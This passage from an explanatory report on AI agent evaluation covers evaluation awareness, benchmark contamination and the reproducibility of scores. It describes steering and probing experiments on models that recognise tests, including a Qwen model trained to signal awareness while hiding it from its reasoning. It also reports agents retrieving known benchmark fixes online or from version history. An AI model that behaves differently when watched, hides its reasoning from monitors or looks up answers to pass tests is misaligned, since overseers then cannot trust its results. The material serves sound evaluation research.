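should make the model treat its situation less like a test, and adding αv should do the opposite. The number α sets the strength. Because the researcher changes the activations and then observes the behaviour, steering is an experiment and can provide evidence of cause, which a probe can't.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how Anthropic made four steering directions from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with an assistant having a conversation, and another contrasted fiction with reality. As a control, Anthropic also steered the model with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, to check whether any disturbance would make the model behave worse.

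Steering against the "testing" direction made the model write about tests less often and misbehave moderately more in automated audits. In these audits, another model plays out many risky situations with it. The steered model misbehaved more often than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. It mainly became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects.

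Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than the audits suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, it would do the same with a real criminal, and steering made it worse at recognizing misuse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the steered model would misbehave more under either one.

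Steering made no clear difference in other tests. Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed or framed anyone, or sabotaged research, with or without steering. It also did equally well on two sets of biology questions, so Anthropic found no sign that it was deliberately underperforming.

These results are reassuring only if steering removed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Before steering, the oracle detected unspoken awareness in a very high share of runs. After steering, the share was substantially lower but still fairly high, even though the model's remarks about tests had almost disappeared. Its refusal to blackmail may therefore partly reflect remaining awareness.

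The oracle's figures could also be too high. It examined 50 tokens from each run and counted the run as aware if any of them showed a sign of awareness. If each token had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the oracle would flag 64% of runs in which the model was unaware.

Anthropic steered at a strength of about a tenth of the typical size of the activations because anything much stronger began to produce garbled or strange output. This is a general weakness of steering, since a weak push may leave the awareness in place and a strong one may damage abilities that the test depends on. The train prompts help guard against mistaking a general disturbance for an effect of awareness, but they can't show what else the "testing" direction contains.

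### Measuring awareness without measuring its effect

Later Claude models show more awareness by several measures. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For its newest models, Anthropic also gives an investigator interpretability tools and has it review each audit transcript. A judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the share of transcripts that reached this score:

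| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a fair complaint. A score of 6 could mean that the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or that it went along with one because it assumed nobody would get hurt. A reader who wants to correct the audit results for awareness would need to adjust them in opposite directions in these two cases.

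Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model may notice that it is being tested but should behave the same way regardless. By that standard, the effect of recognising a test on the model's behaviour matters more than the recognition itself. A model that recognised every test but never changed its behaviour would meet the standard, and its test results would still be a good guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

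Researchers disagree about how large the effect usually is. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which steering changed models' behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. They also cite a 2026 study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about tests in the reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers.

An evaluator can sometimes measure the effect without access to internals. peralice did this in the experiment described earlier, where adding one sentence about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 take a planted shortcut much less often. The result shows the effect's direction and size, which the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 does not. However, it covers only one artificial task and can't show how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test without being told.

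### A model built to hide its awareness

To find out whether probes and other readouts can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Asking the model afterwards isn't good enough, because the question may give it the idea. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark isn't enough either, because the model may have taken it for an ordinary request.

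In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues described a model they had built to reveal its awareness in a form the readouts wouldn't detect. They generated 164,470 fictional documents about a company whose X100 models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on these documents and told it in the prompt that it was an X100 model. It began to add the sign, but it also wrote at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers therefore used another language model to edit those passages out of its reasoning, then trained Qwen further on the edited versions. The finished model usually added the sign without writing about tests.

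| Type of input | Answers with the sign | When told it is an evaluation | When told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign is clearly related to evaluation, since one sentence in the prompt could switch it on or off. But it rarely appeared in agent tasks. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, it appeared in only 6.3% of answers when the prompt said that this was an evaluation, and in none otherwise. The training had used ordinary questions and answers, and the behavior didn't carry over to tool use.

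The researchers then tried to predict the sign before it appeared, using the model's activations. They tested ten probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words by estimating its average effect on the model's later output. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. These methods generally worked best on activations from just before the model began to reason.

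| AUC just before the reasoning | WildChat | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best Jacobian lens readout | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Probe from the best steering direction | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. On Triggers, no readout in the table was distinguishable from chance. The high scores on BBH are weak evidence for the readouts, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97. A readout could therefore score well by detecting that word.

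Even the medians are probably too high. For the activation oracle, the researchers tried 18 readouts and reported the one with the highest median on these same four datasets. The oracle's special training added little, since the ordinary Qwen model scored 0.58 without it when they again picked the best of 18 readouts.

The direction in the last row of the table was a poor detector, but it was the best of those tested for steering. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can thus influence a behaviour without predicting well when it will occur. Anthropic took some of its steering directions for Opus 4.6 from the same earlier research. The effects it found by steering could be real even if those directions would make bad probes.

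Steering still had less effect than a plain sentence telling the model that this was not an evaluation. On MMLU, steering lowered the share of answers with the sign from 99.7% to 90.6%, while the sentence lowered it to 0.1%. But telling the model that it was in deployment left the share at 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can also be evaluated.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably detect unspoken awareness, even when the cues are obvious. This assumes that the sign correctly labels awareness. The sign tended to appear where the original Qwen model had remarked that a question looked like an exam question. It was slightly less likely to appear where Qwen had been suspicious about the purpose of a request, which is the kind of awareness that matters most in safety tests. A readout that detected this suspicion would have scored lower as a result. The study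 is therefore strong evidence that the readouts can't predict the sign, but weaker evidence that they miss awareness. It also covers only one model, because each one takes a lot of resources to build and check.

### Closed models and new versions

Outside researchers can use these methods only on models whose weights they can run. This is why the studies of tool decisions, hidden rules and hidden awareness all used GPT-OSS, Gemma or Qwen, which are much weaker than the leading commercial models. Outsiders can test how a sentence in the prompt changes the behaviour of a closed model such as Mythos 5.2, but they can't read or steer its activations, or repeat the analysis behind Anthropic's 43% figure.

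A developer with full access has to redo much of the work for each new model. A probe's weights apply to one particular model's activations, and Tatsat and Shater warn that sparse features may change between versions of a model or when the autoencoder is trained differently. A warning threshold that suited the old agent could flag far too many or far too few of the new agent's runs. To choose a new threshold, the developer needs labelled examples of the new agent behaving badly, which are scarce when bad behaviour is rare.

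## How does contamination enter an agent test, and what exposes it?

Contamination means that an agent has access to the test answers, which can happen in four ways. In the refund test, the model might have learned the benchmark's answer key from its training data. An agent with web access might find the key during the run. The designers might have left a copy on the computer where the agent works. Or the scaffold might include the same customer's solved case in the prompt as a worked example. In each case, the agent would decline the refund and leave the database in the right state, so the outcome doesn't show where the answer came from.

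### Answers in the training data

Programming benchmarks built from open-source projects are especially prone to contamination because the bug reports and fixes are public. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. OpenAI retired it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models having seen some of the answers in training.

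OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. This percentage applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because models often failed them, so faulty tests were bound to be over-represented. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share may be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but if a model usually passes a task, that is good evidence that the task's tests don't reject most correct work.

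In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

Faults like these can expose contamination. Skill alone won't tell an agent the name of a function that it has never heard of, but a model that remembers the original fix will know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning recalled that Django, the web framework in question, had added it in about version 4.1. The pass raised the suspicion, and the transcript explained it. (A good Django programmer might also have read those release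 notes. Remembering them is useful at work, though it spoils the test.)

OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this worked for, so we can't tell how much of any score came from memory.

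Asking a model to recite a fix needs only black-box access, but a model that fails may still have learned something from the fix. Another black-box method is to set a task that should be impossible without prior knowledge. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) asked models which files a fix would change, while giving them almost no information about the project. The models did six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on comparison tasks. Some of the gap could come from general familiarity with the projects. SWE-bench draws on only 12 Python projects, several of them famous, and a model that knows a project well can guess which files a fix would change.

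The most direct evidence of contamination would come from the training data, but outsiders rarely see it, and even full access to a model's weights doesn't provide it. Researchers who have the data can compare it with the test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to the training data. Problems with many near-copies in the training data may also be easier, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

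### The recommended successor

OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has a public set from 11 code repositories, a held-out set from 12 others, and a commercial set from 18 private repositories owned by start-ups. For the two open-source sets, Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, hoping this would discourage companies from training on them. This may have helped a little, since OpenAI's memory test found fewer and milder cases of contamination on the public set, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

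A licence doesn't remove copies from the internet. *AgentSeal*, an audit published on a Hugging Face forum, searched public code collections for traces of the 731 public tasks. It found definite overlaps for 12 tasks and copies of unknown date for 234. These figures show what was available to train on, which may differ from what any developer used.

The tests were the bigger problem. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4%, the 30% is a share of the whole public set.

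Meanwhile, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That looks suspiciously high, because roughly a quarter of the tasks had faults that penalised correct work. Other faults let incomplete work pass, and agents can sometimes pass a faulty task honestly, but they can also pass by looking up the answer.

### Answers found online during the run

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected a BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 running as a team of agents. An improved check had flagged 11 problems that the model answered using benchmark material instead of research. In two of them, the model had first worked out which benchmark it was taking. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the 11 problems. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

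Those two problems hardly affect the score, but they make contamination harder to prevent. Blocking known leaks keeps an agent from using one it comes across by accident, but an agent that recognises the benchmark can search for sources that nobody has blocked yet.

Anthropic corrected its single-agent score differently, by marking three newly discovered cases as wrong without rerunning them. Doing the same with all 11 problems in the team version would have lowered that score to 85.94%. That correction would be too harsh, because it assumes the model could not have found any of the answers legitimately.

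A leak inflates a score only where the agent would otherwise have failed. Write k for the share of tasks that the agent passed with a leaked answer, and h for the share of those that it would have passed anyway. Then

inflation = k(1 − h).

For Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, k is 11/1,266 and h is 8/11, which gives 0.24 percentage points.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a study of SWE-Bench Pro at Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own models. An auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without knowing which runs had passed. It found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor has a commercial reason to publish bad results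 for a rival's model, but it also reported a larger drop for its own Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes a repair of the benchmark, reports a similar case. A leading model had copied fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

| Test and model | Passed with a leaked answer | Of those, passed without it | Fall in score |
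|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9% of tasks | 73% | 0.24 points |
| BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 45% | 0.55 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | About 55% | About 74% | 14.1 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, model in the repair by Dan and colleagues | 48% | 68% | About 16 points |

The 55% and 74% for Opus 4.8 are inferred from Cursor's figures, assuming the whole fall came from runs that had used a leak. The fall in the last row is the 114 lost passes divided by 731. For three of the four models, most of the contaminated passes would have been passes anyway. An evaluator would therefore underrate the agent by throwing out every run with a lookup and overrate it by keeping them all.

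Agents also vary from run to run, so some passes will become failures on a rerun even without a leak. Rerunning only the passes can't separate this variation from the effect of blocking leaks. Dan and colleagues cite another repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, that counted changes in both directions. With leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 of its failures became passes, so chance explains little of the difference.

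Lookups on this scale seem to be recent. In its review of older models, CAISI found successful lookups in only 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs, and Cursor's restrictions changed the SWE-Bench Pro score of Opus 4.6 by less than a point. But newer models don't always attempt lookups more often. When Dan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 with an open network, it contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs. The prompt matters too, since Jain saw more attempts when the model had instructions to keep working without stopping.

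To detect that an agent looked up an answer, an evaluator needs a transcript that includes the search queries and the pages returned. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of leak: the search may return pages about the benchmark, a page with the question, or a page with both the question and its answer. They detect the first by matching web addresses, the second by measuring how much text a page shares with the question, and the third with a model judge. On one benchmark, all the judge's flags were correct, and it caught 83% of the cases people identified.

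Agents that search the web can find leaked answers to medical exam questions, which circulate widely on revision sites. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, came across the answers to about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. After seeing a page with the answer, it was right 98% of the time on MedMCQA but only 73% of the time on the harder MedXpertQA, so seeing a leaked answer doesn't guarantee a correct response. On a sample of 100 questions from another older benchmark, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer 60 times.

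Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. That estimate is shaky because it comes from 149 questions, and their main method compares questions where a leak occurred with questions where none did, assuming the two groups are equally hard. Agents probably search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to find a leak. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on questions where its searches had turned up benchmark pages. Anthropic avoided this problem by blocking the source and rerunning the same question.

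### Answers left in the environment

Some agents can find the answer without the internet because it is already on the machine. A SWE-bench task uses a copy of the project from before the fix, but the copy usually comes with its version history, a record of every change. Unless the people who prepare the copy trim this history, it also contains later changes, including the fix.

IQuestLab, a Chinese developer, first reported that its model IQuest-Coder scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to the technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated copies of the test environment that let the model read fixes from the version history. In the official environment, the model scored 76.2%. The difference is 26 tasks out of 500, enough to move a model several places on a leaderboard where scores are close.

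Cursor's images were also out of date. Cursor had downloaded them before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from theirs, so its copies still contained that history. Opus 4.8 searched the history for the fix in 9% of its runs.

The problem is common. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used allowed this kind of leak or web searches for the solutions. Poolside removed the history, offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and checked its own runs with a model judge. A further manual review found no significant cheating.

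An evaluator with the test code and the environment's files can find this kind of leak before any agent runs by looking for anything dated later than the task. The transcript then shows whether an agent used it. Subtler clues are harder to remove. In one task from 2019, Cursor's agent tried to reproduce a bug with the copy of the program installed on the machine. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix, so the agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started searching for the solution.

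### Answers inserted by the scaffold

The agent may also receive the answer without looking for it. Scaffolds often add worked examples to the prompt, and if those examples come from the same pool as the test, they may include the current task's solution. On USACO, a benchmark of 307 programming competition problems, one scaffold put full solutions in the prompt for 107 of them (35%).

Contamination can enter through the agent's scaffold when the examples in its prompt contain the test's answers. Blocking the internet and cleaning the environment wouldn't prevent this, and inspecting the benchmark's code wouldn't expose it. The evaluator needs the scaffold's code or a transcript with the complete prompt, and a reviewer who starts from the agent's first action will miss the problem. Someone comparing scaffolds by score alone would see a large improvement and probably credit the scaffold's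 design. Running the same model without the examples would show how much of the gain depends on them, but the evaluator has to read the examples to find out that they contain the answers.

Task descriptions can also reveal answers. Dan and colleagues classified 22 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as leaking the solution or details of the tests. One description specified which block of code to change and in which function. They rewrote it to describe only how the program should behave. Reviewers find this fault hard to judge. Of the 45 flags that the engineers rejected, 26 were claims of leaked solutions, presumably because a precise specification and a hint can look alike.

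### SWE-Bench Pro after the repair

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, so they changed or removed about two-thirds of the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags raised by two audits. Whenever they changed a task's description, another engineer who had seen neither the original description nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the new description and pass the hidden tests. This checks that the new description gives enough information to pass the tests, but not whether it gives too much away.

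The new version also blocks the ways contamination can enter during a run. The agent can connect only to the model it runs on, the version history no longer contains the fix, and grading takes place in a fresh copy of the environment.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and every task is solved by at least one tested system, so the benchmark can no longer rank the strongest agents. It still separates weaker ones, and the tested systems score between 52.9% and 98.0% on a harder subset of 51 tasks.

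The repaired tests still have gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong fixes that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. One fix was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. An agent would need to know or guess the tests to write that, so memorisation is again a risk. The public tests may enter training data, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't address what a model memorised earlier. The 99.4% result may be entirely legitimate, but the safeguards can't establish that.

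### What the usual defences leave open

Benchmark developers add the same unusual string, called a canary string, to every file, and companies that train models agree to leave out any document that contains it. These strings differ from the hidden canaries described earlier. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for canary strings and putting passwords on published test sets. Canary strings fail when someone copies a question to a forum without the string, and they can't protect a fix that was public before the benchmark existed.

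Fresh tasks protect better against memorisation, because a model can't have trained on a bug report written after its training ended. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep collecting such tasks. But the fix for a real bug may be online by the time the agent is tested, so the evaluator still has to control network access. New tasks also need new checks. The 404 hours spent on SWE-Bench Pro come to about two hours for each of the 200 flagged tasks, and a benchmark that changes every month would need this work repeated.

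Blocking websites works best when the task doesn't need them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the simplest arrangement, in which the agent has no network access and no version history after the original bug report. A web research test needs network access, so for Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks a list of sites, has a model review every transcript, checks the flagged ones by hand and marks answers wrong where contamination is confirmed. Its first review missed three cases, which an improved review later caught. The correction lowered the score by only 0.1 points. However, blocklists and reviews can only cover leaks that somebody has thought to look for.

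Restrictions also change what the test measures. Programmers routinely read old code changes and search the web, and an agent that does both well is more useful. Cursor's stricter set-up still let agents download packages from approved sites. Jain argues that some tests should leave access open, as long as the set-up is clearly described alongside the published score.

### Publishing the tests or keeping them secret

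Private tasks are the most complete defence against agents recalling answers or looking them up. OpenAI wants more benchmarks written privately by experts, and Cursor prefers tests built on code that isn't public. This protection can still weaken over time. Testing a closed model means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, and a developer that tunes its agents against a private set for long enough will learn the set's patterns.

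The larger drawback is that outsiders can't check the work. OpenAI and Scale AI found SWE-Bench Pro's faults by comparing descriptions, tests and reference fixes, and because V2's tasks were public, other researchers could look for its remaining gaps. Readers of the commercial set's scores can't tell whether it has similar faults. Companies' internal benchmarks are even more opaque. Ganhotra points to the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal) without disclosing the tasks or how they were vetted.

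As a remedy, Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Alongside each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions there were against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also score any cleaner part of the benchmark separately. Companies would have to do the same for internal benchmarks.

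A company can keep its test questions secret and still publish the number of faulty tasks, the rate of lookups in its transcripts and the score when lookups are blocked. Some of this information already exists. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their scores, and that OpenAI published the results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could have recalculated old scores using only the sound tasks.

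Publishing a test's unstated requirements while it is still in use would give future agents hints, so it makes more sense to write them into the task, as Dan and colleagues did. Answers can more easily stay secret during an audit, because a developer can publish the harness, the grader and a sample of tasks made in the same way as the private ones, and show the rest to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Without such a reviewer, readers would have to trust a private benchmark's audit trail without being able to check it.

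## Can the result of an agent test be reproduced?

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and no leaks can give a different score the next time someone runs it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still weren't sure which score to cite. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and the version label on the official one had since changed.

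Reproducing a result can mean three things. An evaluator can rerun the same agent on the same set-up, which shows how much the score varies by chance. Another team can rebuild the test from its published description, which also shows whether the description left out anything important. Or someone can run the same models with a different scaffold to see whether a conclusion such as "model A is better than model B" still holds.

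In *AI Agents That Matter* (July 2024), an early account of the problem, Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times each and found that many of the reported scores were higher than the best of the five runs. If a published score came from one more run of the same agent, it would beat all five about one time in six. Finding many scores that high suggests that developers published lucky runs or tested under different conditions.

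Agent tests were run under many different conditions. HumanEval has no example tests for 3 of its 164 problems, so some developers dropped those problems and others wrote the missing tests. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so posting tasks fail more often when the harness runs them one after another. The developers of two agents had used grading code that passed some wrong answers. These problems were harder to notice because one run of a popular agent on all of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, and few teams would pay for five runs.

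### How uncertain is a score from one run?

Suppose an agent runs once on each of 50 tasks and passes 20 of them. The standard error describes how far such a score typically falls from the agent's true success rate on tasks of this kind. With pass-or-fail grading it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

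Part of this uncertainty comes from which 50 tasks the benchmark happens to contain. The rest arises because the agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. Let x be the agent's chance of passing a given task, and let the harness run each task K times. Then

SE² = (V_tasks + V_runs/K)/n,

where V_tasks is the variance of x across tasks and V_runs is the average of x(1 − x), the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. The three agents below all average 40% on 50 tasks.

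| Agent | SE with 1 run per task | 5 runs | 20 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task with probability 0.4 | 6.9 points | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Always passes 8 tasks, passes 24 half the time, never passes 18 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Always passes 20 tasks, never passes 30 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The third agent scores exactly 40% every time, so its result is reproducible on these tasks, but it could easily score 30% or 50% on 50 new ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that we can ignore the variation between tasks only if we care about just these tasks.

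A common mistake is to treat five runs of 50 tasks as 250 independent results. That gives a standard error of 3.1 points for all three agents, which is right only for the first. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task before calculating anything else. Related tasks cause a similar problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, so its error bars may need the same correction.

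### Rerunning the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, it should always pick the most likely one.) Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

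Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the environment started from the same state each time.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. The software that runs a model rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests it handles together, and a tiny difference can change a token. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

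A temperature of zero can also change what the evaluator is measuring. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Doing so may turn tasks the agent sometimes passes into tasks it always passes or always fails. This moves variance from V_runs to V_tasks, where more runs can't reduce it.

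Suppose one run's score has a standard deviation of σ, and two agents truly differ by δ on the same tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly 16σ²/δ² runs of each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical σ of 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points after a single run.

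An evaluator can detect smaller differences between two agents from the same runs by pairing their results task by task. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out. By Wang's estimate, two models that each pass about half of HumanEval's problems must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Pairing the results and averaging over several runs lowers that to between two and four points. The noise that remains after pairing is mostly variation between runs, so reruns help more with comparing two agents than with estimating one agent's ability. Pairing requires each agent's result on each task, but many leaderboards publish only totals.

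### Four scientific tasks and 432 configurations

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (October 2026) studied how much of an agent's score depends on its configuration and how much on chance. Their agents worked on a computer where specialist scientific models were already installed. To do well on three of the four tasks, an agent had to find the right specialist model and write the code to run it. These tasks were to estimate the redshift of 20 galaxies from images, to decide which of 613 DNA sequences were promoters (regions that help switch genes on), and to predict the folded structure of 300 RNA sequences. The fourth task was a set of 152 astronomy questions, on which the specialist was weaker than the agent's own model, so the agent should have ignored it.

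The main study used a full factorial design, running every possible combination of settings for five factors. That gave 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 configurations per task. With five runs of each configuration on four tasks, there were 8,640 runs in total.

| Factor | Settings | Effect: DNA | Effect: galaxies | Effect: RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | None; which specialist to use; how to call it; a full recipe | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
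| Model | Small, medium or large Qwen3.5 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | None; written and discarded; written and kept | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to self-check | None; check; report the expected score; submit only if convinced | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The effect is the gap between a factor's best and worst average scores, divided by the standard deviation between reruns of the same configuration. The score itself is

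G = (S − B)/(R − B),

where S is the agent's result, B is what its model achieves alone and R is what the specialist achieves. An agent that matches the specialist scores 1. The measure makes no sense for the astronomy questions, where the specialist is the weaker of the two.

In 42% of the configurations, the agent submitted an answer in some of its five runs and ran out of time in others. The figure was 18% for the astronomy questions and 72% for RNA folding. Scores also varied when the agent finished. Among runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, differences between configurations explained only 46% of the variance in scores, and differences between reruns of the same configuration explained the rest.

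That share, called the intraclass correlation and written r here, determines how far an average of n runs can be trusted to tell configurations apart:

reliability = nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.46, it takes 4.7 runs to reach 0.8, a common threshold, so Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per configuration.

Five runs shouldn't become a general rule. That figure comes from pooling three tasks, which separately needed 4.1, 7.1 and 7.4 runs, and it leaves out completed runs that did no better than a trivial answer. With those included, the pooled figure is 6.2. The astronomy questions needed 54 runs, because 99.8% of the runs used the weaker specialist and so the configurations scored almost the same. The required number depends on how much the agents differ, and the agents tested here ranged from those with no help to those with a complete recipe. Two agents at the top of a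 leaderboard probably differ much less, so they would need more runs.

Task information had the largest effect on all three tasks in the table. With the full recipe, every completed run on the galaxies matched the specialist's score. More information also made runs faster and cheaper. The ranking depends on the settings, though, because a full recipe is a lot of help and the three models come from one family. In a repeat of the study with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most.

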